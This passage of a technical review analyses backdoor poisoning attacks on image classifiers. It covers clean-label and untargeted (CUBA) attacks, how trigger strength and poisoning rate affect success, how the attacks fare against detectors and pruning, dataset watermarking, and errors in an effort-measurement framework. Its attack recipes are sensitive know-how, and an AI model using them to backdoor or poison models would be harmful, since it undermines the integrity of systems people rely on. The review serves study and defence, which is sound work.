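Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method uses a generative adversarial network, a model that produces images, to blend the bird slightly towards another class. The other, based on adversarial examples, makes small changes to the pixels, chosen to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. In both cases a person still sees a bird, but the network being trained has more trouble recognising it. These examples therefore continue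 to have a strong effect on the network's weights, and the trigger is the easiest feature that will reduce their loss.

With the pixel-changing method, 75 poisoned images gave a success rate above 50 per cent for half of the target classes. The version without any changes was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. Clean accuracy did not visibly drop unless the attacker poisoned the entire target class. In that case, the network relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified every clean image of the class.

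Turner and colleagues also checked the explanation directly. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger in place and stayed high when they removed it, so the network was relying on the trigger to label those images. Adding a little random noise to the images made the attack stronger, presumably because it made them harder to classify, but a lot of noise weakened it. They suggest that a network trained on images with almost no visible content only has to learn to use the trigger when nothing else is there. At test time, however, the trigger has to override a clear picture of a dog or a truck.

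The 75-image attack used a conspicuous black-and-white pattern in one corner. With a fainter pattern, 75 images were not enough, but 300 were. Random cropping and flipping, which trainers often use to add variety to their images, made the one-corner trigger almost useless. When the pattern was repeated in all four corners, cropping and flipping instead increased the success rate. The attacker can also put a faint trigger in the training images and a fully visible one in the test images. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20 per cent of the time, this switch raised the rate to almost 100 per cent.

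| Stage | Ordinary poisoning | Clean-label attack (Turner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a trigger and a target | Any learnable pattern | The same, preferably faint |
| Select images | From the classes to be attacked | From the target class only |
| Make the images harder to recognise | Not needed | Needs another trained model |
| Add the trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Change the labels | Yes | No |
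| Train | Left to the trainer | Left to the trainer |
| Present the trigger | On an input from an attacked class | On an input from any other class, with a bolder trigger if possible |

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025), a paper on defences, lists three jobs for an attacker who changes labels: collecting images, adding the trigger and relabelling. For a clean-label attacker it lists only the first two. The list leaves out making the images harder to classify, which the paper mentions when describing Turner and colleagues' method, so the clean-label attack looks like less work. Changing a label takes almost no effort once the attacker has access to it, whereas making the images harder to classify requires a second model and some knowledge of the data. Turner and colleagues did find that the attack still works, though less well, when the attacker trains that model on a different dataset and with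 a different architecture.

### Size, position and poisoning rate

In a separate study of trigger design, Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored networks across four architectures and three image collections. Most were trained on poisoned images with a square trigger and changed labels. The square's sides were 4, 6 or 8 per cent of the image's width and height, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.5 to 2 per cent.

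The trigger's size affected the attack's success rate more than the poisoning rate did. In one setting with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, enlarging the square from 6 to 8 per cent of the image's width raised the success rate against a ResNet, a common type of image network, from 40 to over 90 per cent. Poisoning more images could also raise the success rate a lot when the trigger was small, but it made little difference when the trigger was large. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the square's area and the poisoning rate each varied by a factor of four. Even the largest square covers only 0.64 per cent of the image.

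Many of the smaller triggers had a success rate of "around 10 per cent" on the two ten-class datasets, which means those attacks failed. A network without a backdoor would score about the same, because Abad and colleagues' formula includes images from the target class.

The best position for the trigger varied by dataset. Small triggers did better in the corners for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where the object usually fills the middle of the picture. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and less regular compositions, the trigger generally had to be in the middle. The choice of colour also mattered, because a black square in the black corner of a digit image changes nothing and the network can't learn to respond to it.

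These networks were harder to attack than many. Abad and colleagues started with networks already trained on other images and froze most of their layers. They found that backdoors are easier to plant when training starts from scratch. The attack failed almost completely on AlexNet, an older architecture, until they unfroze more of its layers. An assessor who treats their success rates as typical may therefore overestimate the effort needed to attack a network trained from scratch.

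Seddik and Seddik describe the trade-off between a trigger's strength and the number of poisoned images with what they call the budget curve, which gives the weakest trigger that reaches a given success rate at each poisoning rate. Besides solving their single-neuron model, they measured the curve for small networks trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. At every poisoning rate, attacks on networks that could adapt their features required a weaker trigger than attacks on networks with frozen features, which agrees with Abad and colleagues' findings on frozen layers.

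It would be natural to conclude that a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that this depends on whether the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. In a linear model with squared loss, the weight that the model learns to place on the trigger is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

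where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in the training images and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. If the trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so training stops there. The weight is largest at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and shrinks beyond that point.

The push on a new input towards the target label is this weight multiplied by the strength of the trigger on that input. Take $A=B=C=1$ and a sticker of strength 1 on the real sign. Training with strength 1 gives a push of 0.5, while training with strength 3 gives only 0.3. If the sticker on the real sign also has strength 3, the push is 0.9. When the two strengths are equal, the push is $A\alpha^2/(B+C\alpha^2)$, which rises towards a ceiling as $\alpha$ grows. This resolves the apparent conflict with Seddik and Seddik, who use the same strength in training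 and on new inputs and find that a stronger trigger works better.

Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger. They found that a trigger works best along directions in which the clean data vary least, which would help explain why one bright pixel in an always-dark corner worked so well for Gu and colleagues.

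A trigger can also be too large. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack on a system that groups images without labels. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels did more damage than a 40-pixel or 60-pixel one. The paper suggests that an oversized patch interferes with the image's content and stops being a simple shortcut. Because the system has no labels to force, the result is only a warning against assuming that a larger trigger always works better.

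### Newer attacks

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make clean-label attacks easier or more reliable. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) combines trigger design with the selection of target-class images that are already hard to classify. Turner and colleagues also used hard images, but they made them instead of finding them. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates its trigger from a fixed formula, without training a model or using any data. Its stated aim is to stay effective at low poisoning rates, where earlier clean-label attacks that avoided optimisation did poorly. If it works as intended, it removes the most demanding stage in the clean-label column of the table.

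*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks, old and new, on four image datasets. The table gives the percentage success rates of BadNets and two recent clean-label attacks against a ResNet with 0.3 per cent of its training set poisoned.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Changed | 100 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 86.7 |
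| Narcissus | Correct | 98.9 | 33.1 | 99.0 | 13.6 |
| Grond | Correct | 76.6 | 43.5 | 74.3 | 1.8 |

On CIFAR-10, Narcissus almost matches the attack that changes labels. On Imagenette, which has larger images, it mostly fails at this poisoning rate, though its success rate reached 86.1 per cent when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the data. A clean-label attacker can't always poison that much of the data, because the poisoned images must come from the target class, which makes up only 1 per cent of the training set in CIFAR-100 and 0.5 per cent in Tiny ImageNet.

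The victim's architecture also affects how often some attacks succeed. BadNets and Narcissus both reached 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 against all three architectures that Tajalli and colleagues tried. WaNet, whose trigger is a barely visible warping of the image, reached 98.5 per cent against the ResNet but only 22.1 per cent against a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

Abad and colleagues had also found that hidden triggers were less effective. In their tests, WaNet succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned. With 2 per cent poisoned, it reached 59 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the plain square. Tajalli and colleagues add that a trigger which is hard to see can still leave clear traces in the network's internal activity or weights. The two clean-label attacks tended to leave smaller traces in the weights but change the image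 more. Narcissus, for instance, used a trigger three times as strong on CIFAR-10 test images as on the training images, much as Turner and colleagues had done with their corner pattern. The trigger's visibility in the training set is therefore a poor guide to how visible it will be when the attacker uses it.

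## Following an attack that accepts any wrong label

An attacker who only wants cars to miss a stop sign does not care how the network classifies the sign instead. Ordinary training needs a specific label for every image, so the attacker has to turn "anything but stop" into an objective that training can minimise. The attacker can give the triggered images random or shifted wrong labels, penalise the network for the right answer, or train it to spread its answers over all the wrong ones.

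With an all-to-one backdoor, the network can output "speed limit" whenever it detects the sticker, regardless of the rest of the image. But real speed-limit signs then get their correct label. To cause an error on every class, the network also has to identify the sign despite the sticker and then output a different label.

### Random and shifted labels

Gu and colleagues drew a new wrong label for each poisoned traffic sign. In *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) drew labels from all $K$ classes, including the correct one, so about a tenth of the poisoned images in a ten-class task keep their correct label by chance.

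When the attacker assigns labels at random, nothing in an image predicts its label. Two almost identical stop signs with stickers may be labelled "speed limit" and "warning", and training on them pushes the weights in different directions. On new images with stickers, the network does best on average by giving each class the probability with which the attacker drew it, which here is $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, including the true one. The predicted label then depends on tiny differences between nearly equal probabilities. If those differences are arbitrary, the network is right $1/K$ of the time and the attack succeeds $(K-1)/K$ of the time, or 90 per cent with ten classes.

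Li and colleagues point out this conflict between spreading the answers and always being wrong. With 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, their success rate was 92.3 per cent, close to the expected 90 per cent. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it was 82 per cent, well below the expected 98 per cent. One possible reason for the shortfall is that a large network can memorise the random labels of individual training images, which teaches it little about new images.

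In principle, an attacker can remove the $(K-1)/K$ limit by drawing only from the wrong labels. Giving each class the next class's label, as in the usual all-to-all attack, also removes the contradictions between examples. *BadBone* found such shifted labels much more effective than random ones, but anyone who knows the shift can predict the wrong label from the true one.

### Training the network away from the truth

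An attacker who controls the training process can plant the backdoor without wrong labels by reversing the sign of the usual loss, $-\ln p_y$, on triggered images. Training then pushes the true class's probability, $p_y$, towards zero on those images.

The reversed loss depends only on $p_y$, so it is equally low whether the network classifies every stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign or spreads them evenly across the wrong classes. Training favours the first outcome. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts these scores to probabilities. A training step on the reversed loss pushes the true class's logit down with strength $1-p_y$ and each wrong class's logit up with strength equal to that class's current probability. Suppose a stickered stop sign gets 0.90 for "stop", 0.08 for "speed limit" and 0.02 for "warning". The push towards "speed limit" is four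 times the push towards "warning", and the gap widens as "speed limit" gains probability.

In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks With Imperceptible Trigger*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an "evasion loss" and a second network that generated a different trigger for each image. They reported that the backdoored network gave triggered images random wrong labels, with success rates on a ResNet-18 of 96.48 per cent for CIFAR-10, 91.27 per cent for traffic signs and 90.83 per cent for ImageNet.

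Wu, who worked on that paper, later re-examined the method with Zhang. They took 1,000 triggered images from a single class and counted the labels. The network put 890 of them in one wrong class, 97 in another and 5 in two others, and it labelled 8 correctly. The untargeted success rate is therefore 99.2 per cent, although most of the errors fall in one class. Wu and Zhang attribute this concentration to networks' tendency to find shortcuts, since the easiest way to leave the true class is to move to the nearest alternative. They show the counts for only one true class, so the result doesn't establish how common the concentration is. Li and colleagues had already warned that a high loss on the true label doesn't necessarily spread the answers across classes, since a targeted attack also produces a high loss.

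The collapse does not hurt an attacker who will accept any error, unless the attacker also hopes to evade detectors that look for a favoured wrong label.

### How CUBA spreads the errors

CUBA, Wu and Zhang's own attack, changes the loss in two ways. The first concerns the label encoding. Training software usually writes a label as a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, so with the classes stop, speed limit and warning, "stop" is $(1,0,0)$. CUBA flips this to $(0,1,1)$ for triggered images. The loss becomes

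$$-\sum_{t \ne y} \ln p_t,$$

which adds up a penalty for every wrong class $t$. The penalty for a class grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the network cannot neglect any wrong class. The loss is lowest when each wrong class has probability $1/(K-1)$ and the true class has none.

The table compares the three approaches on one stickered stop sign. It gives the reversed loss, the flipped loss, and the average loss for random labels drawn from all three classes. Lower values are better for the attacker's training.

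| Probabilities (stop, speed limit, warning) | Random labels | Reversed loss | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 2.62 | −3.91 | 3.95 |
| 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 1.78 | −3.91 | 1.43 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 2.20 |

With random labels, the loss is lowest for the last row, where "stop" is as likely as any other class. The reversed loss is the same for the first two rows, and only the flipped loss is lowest for the middle row. The flipped loss equals $K-1$ times the average loss over labels drawn uniformly from the wrong classes. Flipping therefore has the same effect on every image that random wrong labels have on average, and the network has no individual random labels to memorise.

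CUBA's other change limits the size of the logits. A network turns logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by five leaves the winning class unchanged but raises its probability to 0.993.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, showed that ordinary training keeps enlarging the logits even after the network labels the training images correctly, because larger logits reduce the loss further. To make networks less confident about inputs unlike the training data, they divided the vector of logits by its norm during training. In one example, an ordinary network was completely confident about an unfamiliar image, while a network trained with their method gave its top class a probability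 of 0.14.

Wu and Zhang apply the same idea to triggered images. Their full loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \ne y} \ln \frac{e^{\tilde z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde z_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tilde z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared logits and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The temperature $\tau$ sets how confident the network can be. Wei and colleagues prove that with normalised logits the ordinary loss cannot fall below $\ln(1+(K-1)e^{-2/\tau})$. With ten classes and $\tau = 1$ this is about 0.80, so no class can have a probability above 45 per cent. A smaller $\tau$ allows more confidence.

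Wu and Zhang argue that overconfidence ties a trigger to a single class. But the flipped loss already favours an even spread without normalisation, and they did not test either change alone, so it is unclear how much the normalisation adds.

In the full-range version of CUBA, the attacker accepts any wrong class. In the narrow-range version, the sum covers only a set $S$ of classes near the true one, and the attacker decides what counts as near. The printed formula for this version checks whether the true class $y$ belongs to $S$. This must be an error, because Wu and Zhang exclude the true class from $S$, and the formula works as they describe only if it checks each class $t$ instead.

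A second network, trained alongside the classifier, generates a trigger for each image, and another term in the loss keeps the trigger faint. Every clean training image is paired with a copy that carries the trigger, so half of the training images are poisoned. Wu and Zhang assume that the attacker controls the images, the training algorithm and the architecture, and then uploads the finished network for others to download. CUBA's results therefore don't show what an attacker who can only contribute training data could achieve.

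### Why the dispersibility score stops at 0.7

The dispersibility score introduced earlier is 1 minus the standard deviation of $p_j$, each label's share of the successful attacks. With $H$ possible labels the average share is $1/H$. If every attack produces the same label, one share is 1 and the other $H-1$ are 0, so the variance is

$$\frac{1}{H}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)^2 + (H-1)\frac{1}{H^2}\right] = \frac{(H-1)^2 + (H-1)}{H^3} = \frac{H-1}{H^2}.$$

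The standard deviation is $\sqrt{H-1}/H$. For ten labels that is $3/10$, which gives a score of 0.7. The score can't reach 0, because ten shares that add up to 1 can't have a standard deviation of 1. The earlier method, with 890 images in one class, scored 0.7325, very close to the lowest possible score.

It is easier to interpret a score as a number of classes. An even spread over $m$ of the $H$ labels has the same score when

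$$m = \frac{1}{1/H + H(1-DS)^2},$$

where $DS$ is the dispersibility score. A score of 0.7 with ten labels gives $m = 1$, and a score of 1 gives $m = 10$.

The score can also mislead if the assessor pools images from different true classes. If the classes are equally common, a shifted-label backdoor gives every label an equal share of the pooled images and scores a perfect 1, although every error is predictable. Wu and Zhang do not say whether they pooled the classes for their main results. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the spread within each true class and then averaging. They use entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is 0 when all the labels are the same, as they are within each class under a shifted-label backdoor, and $\ln K$ when they are evenly spread.

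### CUBA's results

Wu and Zhang tested CUBA on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). They ran the narrow-range version with five acceptable labels and with two. The last column gives their scores, converted with the formula for $m$.

| Dataset | Acceptable labels | Success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Honest network (%) | Dispersibility | Equivalent even spread |
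|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | All wrong | 99.99 | 99.45 | 99.58 | 0.907 | 5.4 of 10 |
| | Five | 99.98 | 99.54 | | 0.916 | 4.2 of 5 |
| | Two | 99.96 | 99.53 | | 0.934 | 2.0 of 2 |
| GTSRB | All wrong | 99.94 | 98.36 | 98.69 | 0.985 | 30.6 of 43 |
| | Five | 99.86 | 98.41 | | 0.990 | 5.0 of 5 |
| | Two | 99.89 | 98.43 | | 0.991 | 2.0 of 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | All wrong | 99.79 | 93.49 | 93.91 | 0.927 | 6.5 of 10 |
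| | Five | 99.77 | 93.66 | | 0.958 | 4.8 of 5 |
| | Two | 99.71 | 93.87 | | 0.984 | 2.0 of 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | All wrong | 98.84 | 74.60 | 74.98 | 0.971 | 10.4 of 100 |
| | Five | 98.71 | 74.67 | | 0.976 | 4.9 of 5 |
| | Two | 97.68 | 74.64 | | 0.976 | 2.0 of 2 |

The attack almost always caused an error, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points. The scores make the spread of errors across labels look more even than it was. CIFAR-100 has a higher full-range score than CIFAR-10, 0.971 against 0.927, but an even spread over only about ten of its hundred classes would also produce 0.971. The narrow-range attacks came much closer to an even spread over their few labels.

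The success rates have two weaknesses. First, Wu and Zhang report the honest network's accuracy on clean images but not on triggered ones. The honest CIFAR-100 network mislabels a quarter of the images even without a trigger, so a good part of the 98.84 per cent would count as success with no backdoor. Some of the trigger generator's patterns might also fool an honest network, since the generator learns to cause errors. Second, success is defined inconsistently for the narrow-range figures. An attack succeeds under the text's definition only if the label falls within the chosen set, but under the printed formula any wrong label counts. If the text's definition applies, the attacker has considerable control, hitting one of two labels 97.68 per cent of the time in a 100-class task.

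Wu and Zhang call the evasion-loss attack the only closely related work and do not compare CUBA with Li and colleagues' random labels. Their results therefore do not show how much the special loss improves on simple relabelling.

### CUBA against defences

Three detectors missed CUBA. STRIP looks for inputs whose label stays the same when other images are laid over them, but the labels of triggered images changed at least as much as those of clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each possible target label, gave all three networks it examined anomaly scores below the alarm threshold. SentiNet, which searches for the image region responsible for a label, found similar regions in clean and triggered images.

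Wu and Zhang attribute the STRIP result to the spread of wrong labels, but the Neural Cleanse result to the complexity of the generated triggers. A targeted backdoor with the same kind of trigger might therefore have escaped Neural Cleanse too. Li and colleagues' experiments are more informative here because their random-label attack used a plain square. Neural Cleanse recovered a similar trigger from a targeted backdoor but failed to reconstruct the square from the random-label attack, which suggests that spreading the labels helps by itself.

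Wu and Zhang also tried to remove the backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network by pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate.

| Share of neurons pruned | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 99.61 | 88.44 | 64.05 | 48.98 | 17.48 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.41 | 86.59 | 76.68 | 34.78 | 25.28 |

Pruning half of the neurons lowered clean accuracy to 77 per cent but still left the attack with a success rate of 64 per cent. Pruning enough to lower the success rate to 17 per cent would leave a network that misclassifies three-quarters of clean images.

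The figures for heavy pruning are hard to believe if any wrong label counts as a success. A success rate of 17.48 per cent would mean that the pruned network labels 82.52 per cent of triggered images correctly, but only 25.28 per cent of clean ones. Wu and Zhang don't say which version they pruned, but the figures make more sense if it was a narrow-range network and they counted only labels within its set. In that case, probably much more than 17 per cent of triggered images got a wrong label, and pruning protected the owner less than it appears from the table.

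Neural attention distillation repairs a network by retraining it on a little clean data under the guidance of a second network. It reduced the attack's success rate to 81.39 per cent after two rounds of training and to 66.89 per cent after ten. Clean accuracy was still 93.61 per cent after two rounds but only 77.34 per cent after ten, so Wu and Zhang's statement that the repair significantly lowers clean accuracy is true only of the longer training. An owner who stopped after two rounds could have removed part of the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.

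When Li and colleagues applied the same repair to their random-label network, clean accuracy fell from 90.59 to 67.98 per cent and the success rate rose from 92.3 to 99.4 per cent. The untargeted formula counts any wrong label as a success, so the rate rises when a damaged network makes more mistakes of every kind.

### Using the errors to prove ownership

Li and colleagues designed their attack for people who publish datasets. Many public datasets are free for research but not for commercial use. An owner who suspects a company of breaking the terms can usually only send images to its model and look at the output. If the owner has hidden a backdoor in the dataset as a watermark, any model trained on it should respond to the trigger. Earlier watermarks used targeted backdoors, so anyone who discovered the trigger could force a chosen label. Li and colleagues wanted the errors to be unpredictable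 so that the watermark would do less damage.

The owner tests a suspect model on clean images that it labels correctly, recording the probability it gives the true label for each image with and without the trigger. A paired statistical test then checks whether the average drop in probability exceeds a margin, which Li and colleagues set at 0.25. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images, the average drop was 0.76 for a model trained on the random-label dataset and 0.002 for a model trained without it. The p-value, the probability of a drop at least as large as the one observed if the true drop were 0.25, was about $10^{-36}$ for the first model and 1 for the second.

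Since a dataset user might notice the wrong labels, Li and colleagues also built a clean-label version. It makes a different faint change to each training image, so that training on the images moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the desired errors would. The objective favors high loss on the true label and high entropy. The owner applies a visible trigger only when testing a suspect model.

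| | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: success (%) | CIFAR-10: entropy | ImageNet subset: clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet subset: success (%) | ImageNet subset: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 92.53 | – | – | 67.30 | – | – |
| Random labels | 90.59 | 92.30 | 2.25 | 62.60 | 82.00 | 2.72 |
| Clean labels | 86.99 | 89.80 | 1.26 | 59.64 | 74.00 | 2.40 |

The highest possible entropy is 2.30 with ten classes and 3.91 with fifty. Random labels on CIFAR-10 almost reached the ten-class maximum, but the clean-label version reached only 1.26, equivalent to an even spread over three or four classes. Clean accuracy also fell further than with CUBA, by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on the ImageNet subset.

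The clean-label version is less dependable in other ways. It works best when the owner targets one source class. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 89.8 to 58.8 per cent when Li and colleagues optimised it for all classes. The owner also has to guess the user's architecture, though the attack still succeeded 74 to 79 per cent of the time on three architectures it was not built for. Li and colleagues add that its performance varies noticeably between training runs. The ownership test still worked, but with a margin of 0.1 it also reacted to a trigger the owner had never used, so its reliability depends on the margin chosen.

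Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call the watermark harmless on the grounds that an attacker cannot determine which wrong label will appear. A trained classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so an attacker with access to the model could try many triggered images in advance and keep those that produce a useful error.

*HoneyImage* (2025) objects that watermarks based on misclassification can hurt legitimate users of a dataset. In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Yiming Li and colleagues (2023) argue that no backdoor watermark can be truly harmless, even though Li had led the work on the untargeted version. They define a watermark's "harmful degree" as the share of verification images that the watermarked model misclassifies, which is the same as the untargeted success rate. By that measure, a more effective watermark is also more harmful. Their alternative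 teaches the model to classify certain difficult images that an ordinary model would get wrong, so the owner can recognise the model by its correct answers on those images.

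## Counting the steps

Targeted and untargeted attacks share most of their stages, so an assessor could find out which takes more effort by listing and counting the steps the attacker has to carry out. Schröder and Breier count steps this way in *RMF* (Risk Measurement Framework), and found 21 in one attack on a traffic-sign classifier.

One paper defines a step as "a non-negative integer that represents a sub-goal the attacker must achieve". Each sub-goal is a step, and the integer is the number of sub-goals. The paper gives four examples: choosing a backdoor, implementing an optimisation function, training on the original dataset and training a proxy classifier. A proxy classifier is the attacker's own network, which stands in for the victim's. The clean-label attack uses one to make images harder to recognise.

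### From attributes to indicators

The framework follows ISO/IEC 27004, an international standard on measuring information security. Its first edition, ISO (2009), defines the stages that lead from a property of interest to a judgement about it.

| Stage | What it is | In the traffic-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of the thing under study | The attacker's knowledge |
| Base measure | A value for one attribute, obtained by a stated method | 10 steps |
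| Derived measure | A combination of two or more base measures | 10 + 6 + 5 = 21 steps |
| Decision criteria | Thresholds or targets that show whether to act | None given |
| Indicator | An evaluation that applies the criteria to the measures | "Critical" risk |

The word "critical" comes from a scale of minor, major and critical risks published by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. Schröder and Breier don't state how many steps or how much damage separates a critical risk from a major one. They call the attacker's effort low but acknowledge that they have no figures for other attacks to compare it with.

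ISO/IEC 27004 is for organisations that want to measure their own security management. The first edition's running example is how well staff know the company's security policy. Schröder and Breier cite the second edition and refer to its "requirements", but ISO (2016) describes that edition as non-binding guidance. The measurement model is now in an annex, and a third edition should appear before 2028, according to ISO27001security's commentary *ISO/IEC 27004*. Following the standard helps readers see how an assessor got from raw observations to a rating, but it doesn't establish that a step is a good measure of effort.

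The standard requires a base measure to be functionally independent of other measures, and ISO (2018) keeps this condition in its later vocabulary. But Schröder and Breier describe the attacker's goal as what the attacker has to do given their knowledge, so the counts for goal and knowledge may overlap. Training a proxy classifier, for instance, could belong to either. Without a rule for assigning actions to attributes, an assessor might count the same action twice.

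The standard also distinguishes types of scale. On a ratio scale, equal distances stand for equal quantities, and zero means none of the attribute. The number of sub-goals is on a ratio scale, but effort measured in sub-goals is not, because each sub-goal adds one to the total however hard it is. Choosing a yellow square as the trigger might take a minute, while training a proxy classifier takes data, a suitable computer and some skill. An attack with 20 sub-goals therefore isn't necessarily twice as hard as one with 10, and it could be easier.

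ISO calls a measurement method subjective if it relies on human judgement and objective if it relies on numerical rules. Adding 10, 6 and 5 is objective, but the total depends on the subjective decision that the attacker's knowledge amounts to ten steps.

### How the framework records effort

Four of the attributes come from the 2020 risk framework. In it, Breier and colleagues define the attacker's knowledge as how much information the attacker has about the model and data. *RMF* turns this into a "white-box or black-box attack described in steps". A white-box attacker knows the network's internal details, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and see its outputs.

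It's unclear what a knowledge step is. Ten steps could mean ten facts the attacker needs, or ten actions the attacker must take to learn them. An employee of the company that built the network might already know all ten facts, so the same attack would take that person fewer actions.

Schröder and Breier adapt their approach from Doynikova and colleagues, who separate the attacker's characteristics from data that an observer can record during an attack. Knowledge is a characteristic of the attacker, so the assessor infers it from what the attack involves, whereas a computer can record time and hardware use directly.

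The framework gives an assessor four results: total steps, time in seconds, computing resources and extent of damage. Schröder and Breier keep the results separate because they have no common unit for seconds, megabytes, percentages of a processor and numbers of steps. They conclude that a single value can't represent the attacker's effort.

Adding up the steps gives equal weight to a knowledge step, a goal step and a specificity step, although nothing shows that they take similar amounts of work. Reporting the three counts separately is safer than reporting their sum.

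### The traffic-sign case

The attacked model was a small image classifier with two convolutional layers and 43 outputs, one for each kind of German traffic sign. Its layer sizes imply about 1.4 million weights. Schröder and Breier gave it no defences, to find the most damage an attacker could do and the least effort it would take. They used the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, run with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of ready-made attacks. They say they poisoned a randomly chosen half of the training images, with label 10 as the target.

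| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | 10 steps |
| Attacker's goal | 6 steps |
| Attack specificity | 5 steps |
| Total | 21 steps |
| Attack time | 1,037.23 seconds |
| Processor use | 9% |
| Graphics memory | 8,137.81 MB |
| Accuracy before and after | 0.94 and 0.06 |
| Reported extent of damage | 4.62 |

The reported time of a little over 17 minutes includes training the network. In an ordinary poisoning attack the victim does the training, so the attacker doesn't spend all of that time. Schröder and Breier don't report how long the same network takes to train on clean data, which would show how much time the attack adds.

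The hardware figures are also hard to apply to other computers. The framework defines computing resources as the minimum an attacker needs, but the figures show what one machine used. Nine per cent of a slower processor's capacity would be a different amount of computing. The test used an RTX 3060 Ti graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and the attack used almost all of it. Some machine-learning software reserves most of a card's memory whether or not the job needs it, so a smaller card might have been enough.

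Schröder and Breier overstate the size of the dataset, and this needs correcting before anyone uses their figures to estimate effort. Their 133,000 images and 70 labels describe the larger collection from which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues selected the dataset, as *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011) explains. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues discarded rare signs and short sequences, and kept at most 30 images of each physical sign. This left 43 classes, which matches the classifier's 43 outputs. Their later paper, *Man vs. Computer* (2012), gives the dataset's size as 51,840 images, of which 12,630 are for testing. That leaves 39,210 for training, so half of the training set would be about 19,600 images, compared with 66,500 if the set had 133,000.

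Even 19,600 images, about half of the training set, are too many for a clean-label attack, which poisons only images from the target class. If the classes are numbered from zero, as usual, the target label, 10, is the no-overtaking sign for lorries over 3.5 tonnes. In test results printed by PyImageSearch, a tutorial site, 660 of the 12,630 test images belong to this class. Stallkamp and colleagues kept the class proportions the same in the training and test sets, so roughly 2,050 training images should have label 10.

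Schröder and Breier may have meant half of the target class, which is about 1,000 images. Or they may have taken images from every class and changed their labels to 10, in which case the attack wasn't clean-label. The difference affects the number of steps as well as the amount of data. An attacker who changes labels doesn't need to make images harder to recognise, so the attack no longer requires the proxy classifier or the optimisation.

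### Checking the damage figure

The extent of damage combines accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score. For each class, precision is the share of images given that class's label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's images that get the right label. The F1 score combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ as $2pr/(p+r)$. Schröder and Breier subtract each of the four scores from 1, so that a lower score counts as more damage, and add the results.

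| Score | Clean | Clean, inverted | Poisoned | Poisoned, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average recall | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| **Sum** | | **0.22** | | **3.89** |

The poisoned scores add up to 3.89, but *RMF* gives 4.62, which is impossible because four scores between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 4. The clean network's scores add up to 0.22, but the paper gives 0.1. Rounding can't explain either discrepancy, because rounding four scores to two decimal places changes their sum by at most 0.02.

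A fifth score that the paper leaves out could raise the total after the attack from 3.89 to the published 4.62. It couldn't also lower the total before the attack from 0.22 to the published 0.1, because an inverted score is never negative. Anyone using the damage figure should therefore recalculate it from the four scores. The error matters most when comparing the network before and after the attack, where the published totals show damage rising by a factor of 46 and the recalculated ones by a factor of about 18.

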